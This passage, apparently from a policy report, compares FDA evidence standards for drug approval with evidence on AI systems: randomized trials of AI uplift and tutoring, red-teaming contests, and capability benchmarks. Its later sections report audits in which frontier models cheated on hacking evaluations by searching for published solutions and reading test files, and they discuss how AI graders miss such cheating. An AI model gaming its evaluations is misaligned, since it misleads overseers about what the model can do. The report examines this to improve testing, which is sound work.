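| 2024 | 50 drugs | 66% | Conti |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because Zhang's group counted the trials that FDA reviewers had treated as pivotal, while AgencyIQ counted the trials on the drug's original label. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Narayan, Irvin and colleagues, 2026) reports somewhat higher figures, with 76.5% of approvals resting on one trial in 2021 and 69.4% in 2024. It also reports that three or more trials supported 59.1% of approvals in 2016 and only 5.6% in 2024. Although the figures differ, all the counts show a shift toward approval based on fewer trials.

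News reports often put the share of new drugs approved on a single study at about 60%. An Associated Press story on KSAT, *FDA will drop two-study requirement for new drug approvals* (2026), gives this figure for "first-of-a-kind" drugs over the previous five years, without citing a source. The figure fits AgencyIQ's data, in which one-trial approvals have been the majority every year since 2020. But AgencyIQ counts all novel drugs, meaning those the FDA has never approved for any use, and many of these are not first-in-class drugs, which work in a new way. The 60% is therefore best read as a share of novel drugs, since neither the story nor AgencyIQ's data separates out the first-in-class ones.

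Zhang's group also found that the design of pivotal trials changed between the mid-1990s and 2015–2017. The share that assigned patients at random fell from 93.6% to 82.2%, and the share that were double-blind, meaning neither patients nor investigators knew who was getting the drug, fell from 79.4% to 67.6%. The share that used surrogate endpoints rose from 48.3% to 59.3%. But the median trial grew from 277 patients to 467 and ran about twice as long. The loss of rigour was concentrated in trials of drugs in the FDA's special programmes for serious diseases. Outside those programmes, 97.6% of pivotal trials in 2015–2017 were still randomized.

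Cancer drugs account for much of this. Of the 17 cancer drugs approved in 2020, 16 relied at least partly on a surrogate endpoint, compared with 12 of the 32 other drugs. *Association between control group therapy and magnitude of clinical benefit* covers 164 approvals for solid tumours between 2012 and 2021 that were supported by randomized trials, 158 of which had only one such trial.

These counts show that the FDA made exceptions for urgent cases until the exceptions outnumbered the approvals that followed the rule, though not that drugs approved on one trial turn out worse. A similar standard for AI could weaken in the same way, perhaps faster, because the developer of a general-purpose system can nearly always name an urgent problem it might help solve.

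### The change of default

Martin Makary, then FDA commissioner, and Vinay Prasad, then head of the agency's centre for vaccines and other biological products, announced the one-trial default in February 2026. They argued mainly that the quality of trials matters more than the number. Even four studies can mislead, they wrote, if the control group gets a substandard treatment, the endpoint is dubious or the company chooses its analysis after seeing the data. They expected reviewers to examine one trial more closely than they could examine several.

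The enzyme case supports Prasad and Makary, since 31 bad studies were worth less than one good one. But their argument shows only that a second trial can't make up for a bad design, not that a second good trial adds nothing. They think knowledge of biology can now provide much of the assurance that a second trial would. Their example is imatinib, a leukaemia drug that the FDA approved in 2001 on the basis of blood counts and that later cut deaths so sharply that the drop is visible in national statistics. It is a fair example of a surrogate endpoint at its best, though they chose it knowing that the drug had worked.

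They also listed cases in which the FDA may still ask for more than one trial, such as when a drug has a "nebulous, pluripotent, or nonspecific mechanism of action" or when a trial measures a short-term or surrogate outcome. A general-purpose AI system seems to fit the first description as well as any product does, and many of its safety tests measure stand-ins for harm. Anyone who cites the FDA's new default as a reason to accept a single study of such a system therefore has to explain why the system isn't an exception, since it looks like one by the FDA's own criteria.

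Former officials disagreed more about how the two men had made the policy than about the science. Janet Woodcock, who led the FDA's drug centre for about 20 years, told the Associated Press that the change made sense and would mainly affect drugs for common diseases, because the agency was already approving cancer and rare-disease drugs on one trial. She added that "implementation will be everything". *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) collected other reactions. Robert Califf, a former commissioner, found the factors in the article setting out the policy reasonable but thought the article too short to explain a policy. Peter Pitts, a former associate commissioner, asked what data supported the decision and whether anyone else had been consulted. Richard Pazdur, who had long led the FDA's cancer work, had told *The Wall Street Journal*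 that the shift, and the way it became public, helped persuade him to leave.

The consumer group Public Citizen was harsher. In *Chaos and Dysfunction at the Food and Drug Administration*, Steinbrook (2026) asked whether an opinion article in a journal was official policy or just the view of two officials, which might be dropped when they left. Prasad's departure became public soon afterwards. Steinbrook also complained of inconsistency. In March 2026 the FDA approved leucovorin for a rare neurological condition based on published case reports and its own literature review, while over about eight months it had rejected or refused to review about 20 drugs for rare diseases. Under the regulations that the Supreme Court upheld in 1973, the agency was supposed to disregard isolated case reports.

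In BioSpace's *FDA's One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution*, the consultant Steven Grossman says that companies used to have to argue that one trial was enough, whereas the FDA now has to say why it needs a second. That moves part of the burden of proof from companies to the FDA without changing the statute. Harpreet Singh, a former FDA cancer official, warns in the same article that one trial may not reveal all the benefits and risks of a drug for a disease as common as diabetes. A popular AI system is closer in this respect to a diabetes drug than to a treatment for a rare cancer, because it has many different kinds of users.

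It is also uncertain how far the policy binds anyone. In STAT's *FDA to lower number of trials required for approval of drugs*, lawyers said it was unclear whether the agency could ignore the two-trial standard altogether, although one thought the law might allow the new default. The FDA put the policy into a revised draft guidance in June 2026 and took comments until 22 September, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Signals Greater Flexibility for Single Trial Drug Approvals*. The FDA page still labels the guidance a draft and "Not for implementation". On 3 December, a column in Clinical Supply Leader, *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply*, was already advising companies how to plan their supplies under the one-trial standard.

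### What proof costs

The economist Sam Peltzman made the classic case against the 1962 law in a 1973 paper. He used data from before the law to predict how many new drugs companies would have introduced without it, and compared the prediction with what happened. Introductions had fallen by more than half. After allowing for the money that patients no longer wasted on ineffective drugs, he concluded that the law had hurt consumers about as much as a 5 to 10% tax on their drug purchases would have.

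Critics replied that the decline had begun before 1962 and had also occurred in other countries. In 1978 Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain, which did not yet require proof of effectiveness. The number of new drugs per dollar of research fell in both countries, but it fell about twice as far in the United States. This suggests that the law slowed innovation, though by less than a before-and-after comparison implies.

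The value of the missing drugs is harder to settle. Peltzman inferred how many earlier drugs had been ineffective from whether doctors kept buying them as they gained experience. This method is valid only if doctors can learn from experience whether a drug works, which the Drug Efficacy Study gives good reason to doubt. If many of the missing drugs would have been as poorly supported as the ones the panels reviewed, patients lost much less than one would conclude from the raw numbers. They would still have lost something, and people who went without a useful drug are much harder to identify than people harmed by a bad one.

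Clinical trials cost an average of $117 million and make up 68% of research and development spending, according to a 2024 study for the US health department cited in eMarketer's *FDA shifts to one-trial approvals, setting new standard for drug reviews*. Prasad and Makary say it easily takes more than seven years to bring a new drug to market. For AI, the time would probably matter more than the money. A leading developer could afford a $100 million trial, but if the trial took three years, the result would apply to a model that few people still used. A drug, by contrast, stays the same molecule for decades, so its maker can spread the cost of trials over a long period of sales.

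### Studies promised for later

Regulators can shorten the wait by approving a product early and requiring further studies afterwards. The FDA does this often. Mitra-Majumdar's group found that 40 of the 49 novel drugs the agency approved in 2020 had at least one required or promised study attached, for a total of 178 studies. AgencyIQ's 2024 analysis found that drugs approved on a single trial generally carry about as many of these requirements as other drugs.

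Companies often finish these studies late or not at all. Steven Woloshin and colleagues followed 614 of them from 2009 and 2010, and reported in 2017 that after five or six years companies had completed only just over half and had not started about a fifth. The record is also mixed for accelerated approval, in which the FDA accepts a surrogate endpoint for a serious disease on condition that the company later confirms the benefit. In 2022 the health department's inspector general found that 104 of 278 such approvals still had unfinished confirmatory trials, and about a third of those 104 had at least one trial past its planned completion date. The company has no such duty if the FDA grants regular approval on a surrogate endpoint, as researchers complain in RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*.

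Penalties have done little to enforce a related duty to publish trial results within a year. A company that misses this deadline can be fined up to $10,000 a day. By 2021, according to Narayan and colleagues, the FDA had issued four notices of noncompliance and collected none of the roughly $19 billion in potential fines.

This part of the record is relevant to Sam Altman's case for releasing AI systems step by step and learning from their use, which depends on somebody gathering evidence after release. A company that already has permission to sell has little reason to hurry towards a result that might make it lose that permission. Regulators are also reluctant to withdraw a product once people rely on it. In 2022 Congress let the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants a drug accelerated approval. An AI regulator could adopt a similar rule, or grant permissions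 that expire unless the promised evidence arrives.

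## Randomized trials of AI with human participants

In a randomized trial of an AI system, investigators randomly assign participants to use the system or go without it. If the groups are large enough, they start out much alike, so if their results differ by more than chance would explain, the system is probably the cause. Researchers have run a number of these trials since 2025, some to test whether AI is useful and others to test whether it is dangerous. They are the closest AI research comes to the trials behind a drug approval, so it is fair to judge them by the drug regulator's criteria.

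Those criteria are in the FDA regulation *Adequate and well-controlled studies* (21 CFR 314.126). It lists seven characteristics, none of which depends on the product being a chemical: a stated objective and plan of analysis, a valid comparison with a control, suitable subjects, an unbiased way of assigning them to groups, protection against bias, reliable measurement, and an adequate analysis.

### Novices in a virus laboratory

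By the summer of 2025, AI models were already outscoring experts on written biology tests, but nobody knew whether they would help beginners do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had almost no laboratory experience. That summer, they spent up to eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, attempting the main steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence.

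Hong's team randomly assigned 77 people to a group that could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 76 to a group that had the internet only. The trial had 39 four-hour sessions and five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring a quantity of RNA. The main outcome was whether a person completed the middle three, which the team called the core sequence. Before the random assignment, everyone had safety training and a four-hour introduction to using AI models, but staff taught no laboratory techniques. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

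The developers' safety classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous requests, were off. The trial therefore tested what the models could do for a novice, and its results don't show how well a safeguard works.

### The seven characteristics, applied

The regulation's first requirement is a clear statement of the study's objectives and a summary of how the investigators will analyse the results. In an AI trial, this means naming in advance the models, the users, the task and the outcome that counts. Otherwise investigators could try many tasks and report only the one that came out as they hoped. Hong's team registered the trial before it began. They registered the detailed statistical plan after the start, but before the analysts knew who had used AI. The largest change they made along the way was to cut the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original figure, after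 the laboratory work had ended. They did not know which group this favoured, so the change does not count against the trial, which meets the requirement.

The regulation recognizes five kinds of control: a placebo, a different dose, no treatment, a treatment already known to work, and historical records of similar patients. A placebo is hard to imagine for a chatbot, since people would quickly notice that it was useless. Most AI trials instead compare the system with whatever people would otherwise use, and the result depends largely on that comparison. Because both of Hong's groups had the internet, the trial measured what AI adds to search engines and YouTube. If the control group had been allowed to use last year's chatbot, the measured uplift would probably have been smaller, although the danger to the public would have been the same. An AI standard would have to specify the comparator,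 because developers would otherwise choose one that made their system look good.

Investigators must also keep the control group away from the product, which is harder with AI than with an unapproved drug. Hong's team blocked AI tools on participants' devices and on the network, but four of the 76 people in the internet group still reported using AI occasionally. Excluding them from the analysis did not change the conclusions.

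The third requirement is that the subjects have the condition under study. A trial of misuse would therefore need to recruit people who resemble the likely misusers. Hong's participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. About four in five were undergraduates, and half were in biological fields. They are reasonable stand-ins for novices, but someone who wanted to make a weapon might be more persistent than a paid volunteer and could work for longer than eight weeks. Nobody can recruit actual attackers, so the trial meets the requirement for novices but only approximately for attackers.

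Random assignment is the easiest part of a drug trial to carry over to AI. In one AI trial, an independent statistician randomly assigned the morning and afternoon sessions, using a public source of random numbers so that anyone could check for tampering. In other AI trials, investigators have to decide what to randomize. Students in the same classroom will share a chatbot, so investigators often assign whole classrooms or courses. Such a trial may include thousands of students but only a few dozen independent units.

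The regulation's fifth characteristic is "adequate measures" against bias among subjects, observers and analysts, such as blinding. Hong's participants knew whether they had AI, but two couriers collected the samples under coded names and mixed the groups together, so neither the staff who tested the samples nor the analysts could tell whose work they were judging. I would count this as a pass, because it is about as much as anyone could do.

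The trial is strong on the sixth characteristic, reliable measurement. Machines counted the living cells and read the DNA, and each sample either met the threshold or did not. Few uses of AI have an outcome this clear. But the outcome is still a stand-in for running a whole project with a dangerous virus, which is harder than completing three separate exercises with a harmless one. Participants did not have to set up a laboratory or obtain materials.

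The last requirement is an adequate analysis. Hong's team included everyone they had randomized, counting the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions as not having finished. This prevents a common distortion, in which a product looks good because the people it didn't help dropped out and were left out of the results. The regulation also says that if a trial is meant to show that two treatments are similar, the report should assess whether the study could have detected a difference. Hong's team did assess this and found that their trial had limited power to detect one.

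### What the null result rules out

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of success by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

The planners chose the number of participants expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to succeed. The work turned out to be much harder than expected, and so few participants succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

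A standard calculation from the same counts puts the difference in completion rates between roughly 10 percentage points lower with AI and 7 points higher. That still excludes the 22-point increase the planners had in mind and the 15-point increase that a panel of experts and skilled forecasters had predicted. A developer could say that the trial passes a non-inferiority test with a margin of 10 points. That margin is loose, however, because only 6.6% succeeded without AI, and a rise of 10 points would mean two and a half times as many successful novices. The trial also lacked a comparison group with help from a human expert.

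The secondary results suggest a modest benefit from AI. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed the trial's threshold for significance. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%. That difference was significant, but a comparison limited to people who stayed is less trustworthy than one that includes everybody. The AI group also finished cell culture about six days sooner. The investigators tracked 22 intermediate steps, and for 21 of them the AI group had the higher completion rate.

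After seeing the data, Hong's team pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Because the team chose this analysis afterwards, a drug reviewer would treat the result as a reason to run another trial. But a regulator who needs proof that an AI model is harmless has to take a suggestive result like this seriously, even though it could be disregarded when deciding whether a drug works.

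It is doubtful how far these results apply to later models, because the participants used models from mid-2025 and developers have since released much more capable ones. In the transcripts, the older models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but in the DNA task they often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Hong's team notes that newer tools built for biology make fewer such errors. If those errors were what held the novices back, a trial today could have quite different results.

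If a weak model helps novices, a stronger one very likely will too, so a positive result stays useful for years. A null result covers little beyond the models in the trial. Drug trials don't have this asymmetry. Users may also get more out of the same system after another year or two of practice. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for the model to look at.

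### Developers who would not work without AI

The biology trial had no trouble finding people willing to go without AI for eight weeks. In software, this has become a serious problem.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial by METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do. METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. The programmers predicted beforehand that AI would cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut the time by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer).

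The slowdown was measured among skilled people working on familiar code with the tools of early 2025, and that result is out of date. The gap between the participants' beliefs and the measured effect is less dated. They were experts judging their own work, and they got the direction of the effect wrong. The 23,000 physicians Upjohn cited had a harder task in judging Panalba, because they saw each patient only occasionally and had no comparison.

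METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. METR (2026) reports that for those ten, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new recruits, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR regards these numbers as weak evidence and thinks the true speedup is probably larger.

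The trouble was in who took part and which tasks they submitted. More developers than before refused to join because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One compared this to walking across a city after getting used to Uber. Another finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder. Some developers now ran several AI agents at once, which made it unclear how to count the hours spent on one task.

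In the regulation's terms, the assignment was still random, but the selection of subjects and tasks was flawed because the trial left out the people and jobs that AI helps most. Randomization only balances the subjects and tasks that enter the study, so it can't correct for the missing ones.

METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, fixed tasks that the developers do not choose, and assigning each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI. The last option would stop people from holding back tasks, but it would make it even harder to recruit AI enthusiasts. Drug researchers have a similar difficulty once an effective treatment exists, because patients will not accept a placebo, so they usually compare the new drug with the old one. An AI company could likewise compare a new model with its predecessor, but that would measure only the difference between the two models,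 not the total effect of using AI. If a regulator wants to know the total effect, the best time to measure it is before the public gets used to the product, which is an argument for requiring trials before release.

### Three tutors, three results

Education is where researchers have come closest to repeating a trial. Results from three large trials of AI tutors came out in 2026. Each trial tested a different product, so they are not replications in the sense used for drugs, but a buyer asking whether AI tutoring works would want to look at all three.

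Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial in Sierra Leone, where teachers used Google's tutor in mathematics lessons. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) studied Khanmigo, the AI tutor of the nonprofit Khan Academy, in remedial mathematics sessions in Tennessee. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues tested a study assistant at the University of Maryland. The table gives effects in standard deviations, a common unit for test scores. Google and Fab AI equate the gain in their trial to moving a student from the 50th to the 60th percentile.

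| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial by | Google and Fab AI | Oreopoulos and Low | Liu and colleagues |
| Units randomized | 48 classrooms | 53 school grades | 30 instructors |
| Length | 8 weeks | 2 school years | 1 semester |
| Control group | Usual lessons | Usual remedial sessions, often with other software | Courses without the assistant |
| Use of the AI | 69% of students reached 12 hours | Median student wrote to it on a third of practice days | About 15% of students ever used it |
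| Outcome | Independent mathematics test | Standard district test | Final course grade |
| Effect | +0.26 | +0.06 to +0.08 per year | −0.37 |

Google has a commercial interest in the Sierra Leone result, but the trial's design reduces the risk of bias. An outside firm wrote and scored the tests without knowing which students had used the AI, and teachers in both groups had the same training. The interval is wide, from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true gain could be trivial or very large. The report describes the treatment as a combination of teaching, planning and technology. Teachers introduced each lesson, put students in pairs to work with the AI, and then led a discussion. Students who were already good at mathematics gained the most.

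In Tennessee, teachers in 14 of the 18 schools used other practice software in at least some of the control sessions. The treated students gained a little more than the control students, about as much as would be expected from earlier studies of Khan Academy's exercises without AI. This may be because students made little use of the tutor. Nearly every student tried it, but the message logs show that the median student wrote to it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake, and most messages were one- or two-word answers or clicks on suggested prompts. Oreopoulos and Low conclude that the practice probably produced the gains, but allow that the tutor may have contributed.

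Khan Academy's founder interprets the same trial more favourably in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*. Khan prefers to quote the paper's estimate of 0.14 standard deviations for the effect of a full year of active participation. That estimate is legitimate, but a school that buys the program gets the effect on everyone it enrols, including students who stop using it. For the same reason, drug regulators generally look first at the results for everyone assigned to the drug.

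The Maryland result is the hardest to take at face value. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that so few students used the assistant that one would expect almost no effect. If only 15% of students used it and the average grade fell by 0.37 standard deviations, users would have had to lose about 2.5 standard deviations on average, enough to drop an average student to the bottom 1% of the class, even though many of them opened it only once.

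So something else probably lowered the grades. With 15 instructors in each group, a few strict graders could have done it, and the instructors graded knowing which group they were in. Or the official assistant may have encouraged students to use other AI tools, whose use the investigators could not see. The estimate for all courses together, rather than only for matching sections of the same course, was −0.29 and was not significant at the usual level. At the end of the term, only two instructors had the assistant in its tutoring mode, and the rest had left it on the default setting, which answers questions directly. Liu's team says that participation in online coursework also fell sharply, so the trial is a reason for caution, but it isn't good evidence that AI tutoring harms students.

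The Maryland study affected a decision about deployment. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that the university's provost asked for the study before offering the assistant to all 40,000 students. According to *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026), the university was still holding the assistant back in October, roughly as the drug law keeps a drug off the market until there is substantial evidence that it works.

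Barshay also describes a study by Liu of another tutor, used by 6,000 middle-school students in Arizona. Students who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar students who used it less. But nobody assigned students to use it, and the more motivated students may have done better anyway. Under the FDA's regulation, a study like this could support a controlled trial but not replace one.

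### Why the results differ

Part of the difference is in what the AI replaced. Qualified teachers are scarce in Sierra Leone, whereas many of the Tennessee students in the control group already had software that adapted to their level. The same tutor could easily look better in Sierra Leone than in Tennessee.

How the AI is used matters at least as much. In Sierra Leone the teacher made the AI a central part of the lesson, while in Tennessee it was one click away and in Maryland it was a link on the course page. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) found in a smaller experiment that AI help was most promising when the exercise made students work through their mistakes. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) also suggests that use matters. Instructors in that trial designed their own AI tools for their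 courses, and learning improved among 7,200 students in 55 science and mathematics classes.

The evidence is mixed on whether AI must be tightly controlled to help students. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) gave some of 334 university students an AI tutor from the start and others only after they had read the material by themselves. Access raised test scores by 0.23 standard deviations, and the students with unrestricted access did better than those who had to wait.

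None of these trials could justify regulatory approval of a product "for education". The Sierra Leone trial supports a narrower claim, that this tutor improves mathematics scores over eight weeks when trained teachers build lessons around it. A drug's label limits its maker to similarly narrow claims. The comparison also shows why a second trial in a different place is more useful than adding students to the first. Google could have enrolled ten times as many classrooms in Sierra Leone without learning what happens when students decide for themselves whether to open the tutor.

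### The limits of testing on people

Users nearly always know whether they have an AI system. They may try harder because they have a new tool, or give up because they lack one, and a trial can't separate these reactions from the effect of the system. The FDA can waive any of the seven characteristics for a particular study if the applicant explains why it doesn't reasonably apply and what will replace it. Blinded assessors and objective outcomes are the natural replacements for blinding the users, as in the biology trial.

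Investigators can blind participants when comparing one AI model with another. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned students preparing for the GRE, a graduate-school entrance test, to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor. The students with an AI tutor did not know which model they had. A regulator could use such a blinded comparison to test whether a new model is worse than the last one.

Speed is a harder problem, because an AI system can change before a trial of it is finished and published. The biology trial ended in August 2025, and its results appeared the following February. The Tennessee trial took two school years, during which Khan Academy changed how the tutor appeared on the screen. In the biology trial, participants received two new models partway through, and in Sierra Leone Google replaced its model with the next version for the last three weeks. Besides the seven characteristics,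 the drug regulation requires that the drug be standardized in identity, strength and quality, so that the result is about a definite product. Google and Fab AI chose not to freeze the model, because real classrooms would use the latest version. That makes the trial more realistic, but its result can't be tied to one exact system.

*StudentBench* offers a partial solution by adding new models to a running trial as developers release them, which saves investigators the months it takes to recruit people and build the tests. They still have to compare each model's students mainly with others who enrolled during the same period, because later students may differ from earlier ones. And no design can shorten the wait for a slow outcome, such as whether a child who learned with AI can do algebra two years later.

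Some questions cannot ethically be tested in a trial. Hong's team used a harmless virus and unconnected tasks so that no participant would learn to make anything dangerous. An ethics board approved the trial, and an advisory board considered whether it was safe to publish the results. These precautions were right, but they mean that the trial measured a surrogate. Investigators also could not ethically measure deaths by giving suicidal people a chatbot that might encourage suicide. In an ordinary drug trial, the volunteers who accept the risk are the ones who bear it, whereas the victims of a biological attack would not have consented to any risk.

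Since 2002, the FDA has been able to approve drugs against threats such as anthrax and nerve agents on the basis of well-controlled animal studies, because it would be unethical to expose volunteers to those threats to test a drug. The rule depends on scientists understanding the disease well enough to choose animals that respond as people do. For the most dangerous uses of AI, the nearest substitute for a human trial is to test the model without any human user, and researchers know much less about how well those tests predict what people will do with the model.

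## Tests run on the model itself

Most pre-release evidence comes from running the model on set tasks and scoring what it does. Testers don't need volunteers for this, and they can repeat automated tests on each new version.

Many of these tests are benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a scoring rule. One is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games from the organization ARC Prize. The games come without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things out. The score compares the number of moves a model needs with the number people needed.

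A dangerous-capability test checks whether a model could do a particular kind of harm. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) covers cyber offence, persuasion and manipulation, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research, and self-replication. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests a model's hacking ability by hiding a "flag", a sequence of letters and numbers, in a simulated computer system that the model has to break into. Each task also has rules about what the model may attack, according to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*.

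Red-teamers have no fixed tasks and make up their attacks as they go. The security company Gray Swan holds public contests with cash prizes. In one that it ran with AISI in spring 2025, participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to misbehave and succeeded 62,000 times (3.4%), according to Gray Swan (2025). In a contest in November 2026, the rate was 2.8%, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the company's safety tests. Both the models and the attackers had changed between the contests, so the drop doesn't show that models became safer. Attackers also differ a lot in skill. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 people who entered in November got any model to misbehave.

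### What the model is compared with

Like a drug trial, a test of a model needs a control to make the result meaningful, and testers often use an earlier model. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network whose designers did not deliberately include a way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 tests on it. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 before an unrelated fault stopped the last one, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older model's failures show that the network wasn't simply easy to break into, but not whether the new ability is acceptable. A developer that compares each model only with the last one never has to decide whether the model's abilities are acceptable.

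The same model without its safeguards would be an even better control for a test of those safeguards, and a more convenient one than any in medicine. But AISI ran the Zero Energy tests only with the cyber safeguards off, so the results, like those of the biology trial, don't show what the safeguards prevent.

Human baselines are easy to misread. ARC Prize says that people can solve all of the ARC-AGI-3 games, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, about 500 members of the public tried the games, and the baseline for each level is the median number of moves among only those who finished it. The same caution applies to the previous version of the test, ARC-AGI-2. Between two and ten people attempted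 each task, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) counts a task as solvable if at least two of them solved it.

When a test has no control, a reader who learns that a model gave dangerous help in some percentage of attempts has to decide whether that rate is high. The FDA would not approve a claim of effectiveness on such evidence alone, but evidence of harm can be worrying without a comparison group, as when a model writes out a working recipe for nerve gas.

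### Answers the model has already seen

Developers train models on a large part of the public internet, which includes many published test questions and their answers. A model that has seen them may score well from memory, a problem called contamination. The usual defence is to keep the questions secret. ARC Prize reports its headline scores only on hidden tasks, and Gray Swan keeps its test items private. *ARC Prize 2025* describes its most closely guarded set as "theoretically free from leakage". The qualification is sensible, because testing a model that runs only on its developer's computers requires sending the questions there. Secrecy also stops outsiders from checking whether the questions are any good. Testers can check for contamination more directly by writing new questions of the same difficulty and seeing whether the score falls.

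Agents can also look up the answer during the test. NIST, the US standards agency, calls it "solution contamination" when an agent uses information it would not have in the situation the test imitates. For *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), the security firm Dreadnode gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks and audited every attempt. The models searched the web for published solutions and read the test software's files. On average, they passed 41.5% of the time but solved only 26.1% of the tasks without cheating, so cheating accounted for more than a third of the passes. Some models' scores were up to five times too high.

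Earlier audits had made cheating look negligible. NIST found it in 0.3% of the logs from one hacking benchmark, while the Dreadnode figures work out to about 15% of all attempts. Newer models, more thorough auditing and differences in the internet access each test allowed could each explain some of the gap. A benchmark score is hard to interpret without an audit for cheating.

Dreadnode also tried telling the models not to cheat. Under the strictest of its three prompts, which threatened automatic failure, their propensity to cheat fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still had passes that involved cheating, and four cheated more under some anti-cheating prompt than without one. That last finding is weak because the audit's 1,518 attempts included only one for each model on each task under each prompt. A model's rate under each prompt therefore depends on 23 attempts and could easily rise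 by chance.

A model that cheats on a dangerous-capability test looks more dangerous than it is, which a cautious regulator might tolerate. But if a developer cites the same kind of score as proof that its product is useful, cheating helps the developer by making the product look more useful than it is.

### Graders that miss things

People can't read millions of transcripts, so testers usually have another AI model grade them. AISI did this when it looked for cheating in its own hacking tests. All five models it examined, from OpenAI and Anthropic, tried to cheat at least some of the time. The rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less than weaker ones, so AISI suspected that the details of training matter more than ability.

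AISI revised its grader several times to reduce false alarms, then used examples of cheating that people had found by hand to estimate how many cases the grader missed. Those examples can't include cheating that the people also overlooked, so AISI treats its rates as lower bounds. Its staff also read the transcripts behind its published capability scores, and AISI says that, to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated the scores.

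An imperfect grader distorts some cheating rates more than others. Suppose it catches 80% of cheating and wrongly flags 2% of honest runs. An agent that cheats half the time will have a reported rate of 41%, which is a bit low. An agent that cheats 1% of the time will have a reported rate of 2.8%, nearly three times too high, because most of the flagged runs were honest. Such a grader understates the difference between good and bad models. People can remove the false alarms by checking every flagged run, but they won't find the cheating the grader missed.

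*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three ways of catching cheating on programming tasks: an AI judge, extra tests hidden from the agent, and a check for edits to the test files. It verified the results against human review. The AI judge worked very well in unambiguous cases, and the hidden tests added little. But ambiguous cases are common in practice. When AISI asked models about their own cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time and often described it as allowed. AISI thinks some of them may have misunderstood the rules. A human grader could misunderstand them too, so a standard would need to define cheating before the test, in enough detail that two graders would agree.

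### One model, two scores

In November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3. It scored 70.3% on the same games with a different harness, which is the software that passes information to a model and carries out its actions.

ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for every developer's model. It lets the model carry notes forward, but the model must choose what to write down. The adapted harness uses memory features that the developer built for its own model. It preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and replaces older material with a summary when the record of the game becomes too long.

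OpenAI had drawn attention to the problem in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the hidden games. Its researchers reviewed the attempts and found that the official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work the game out again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. The test therefore partly measured how well a model copes with lost memory instead of how well it learns. Turning on the two memory features roughly tripled the score on the public games.

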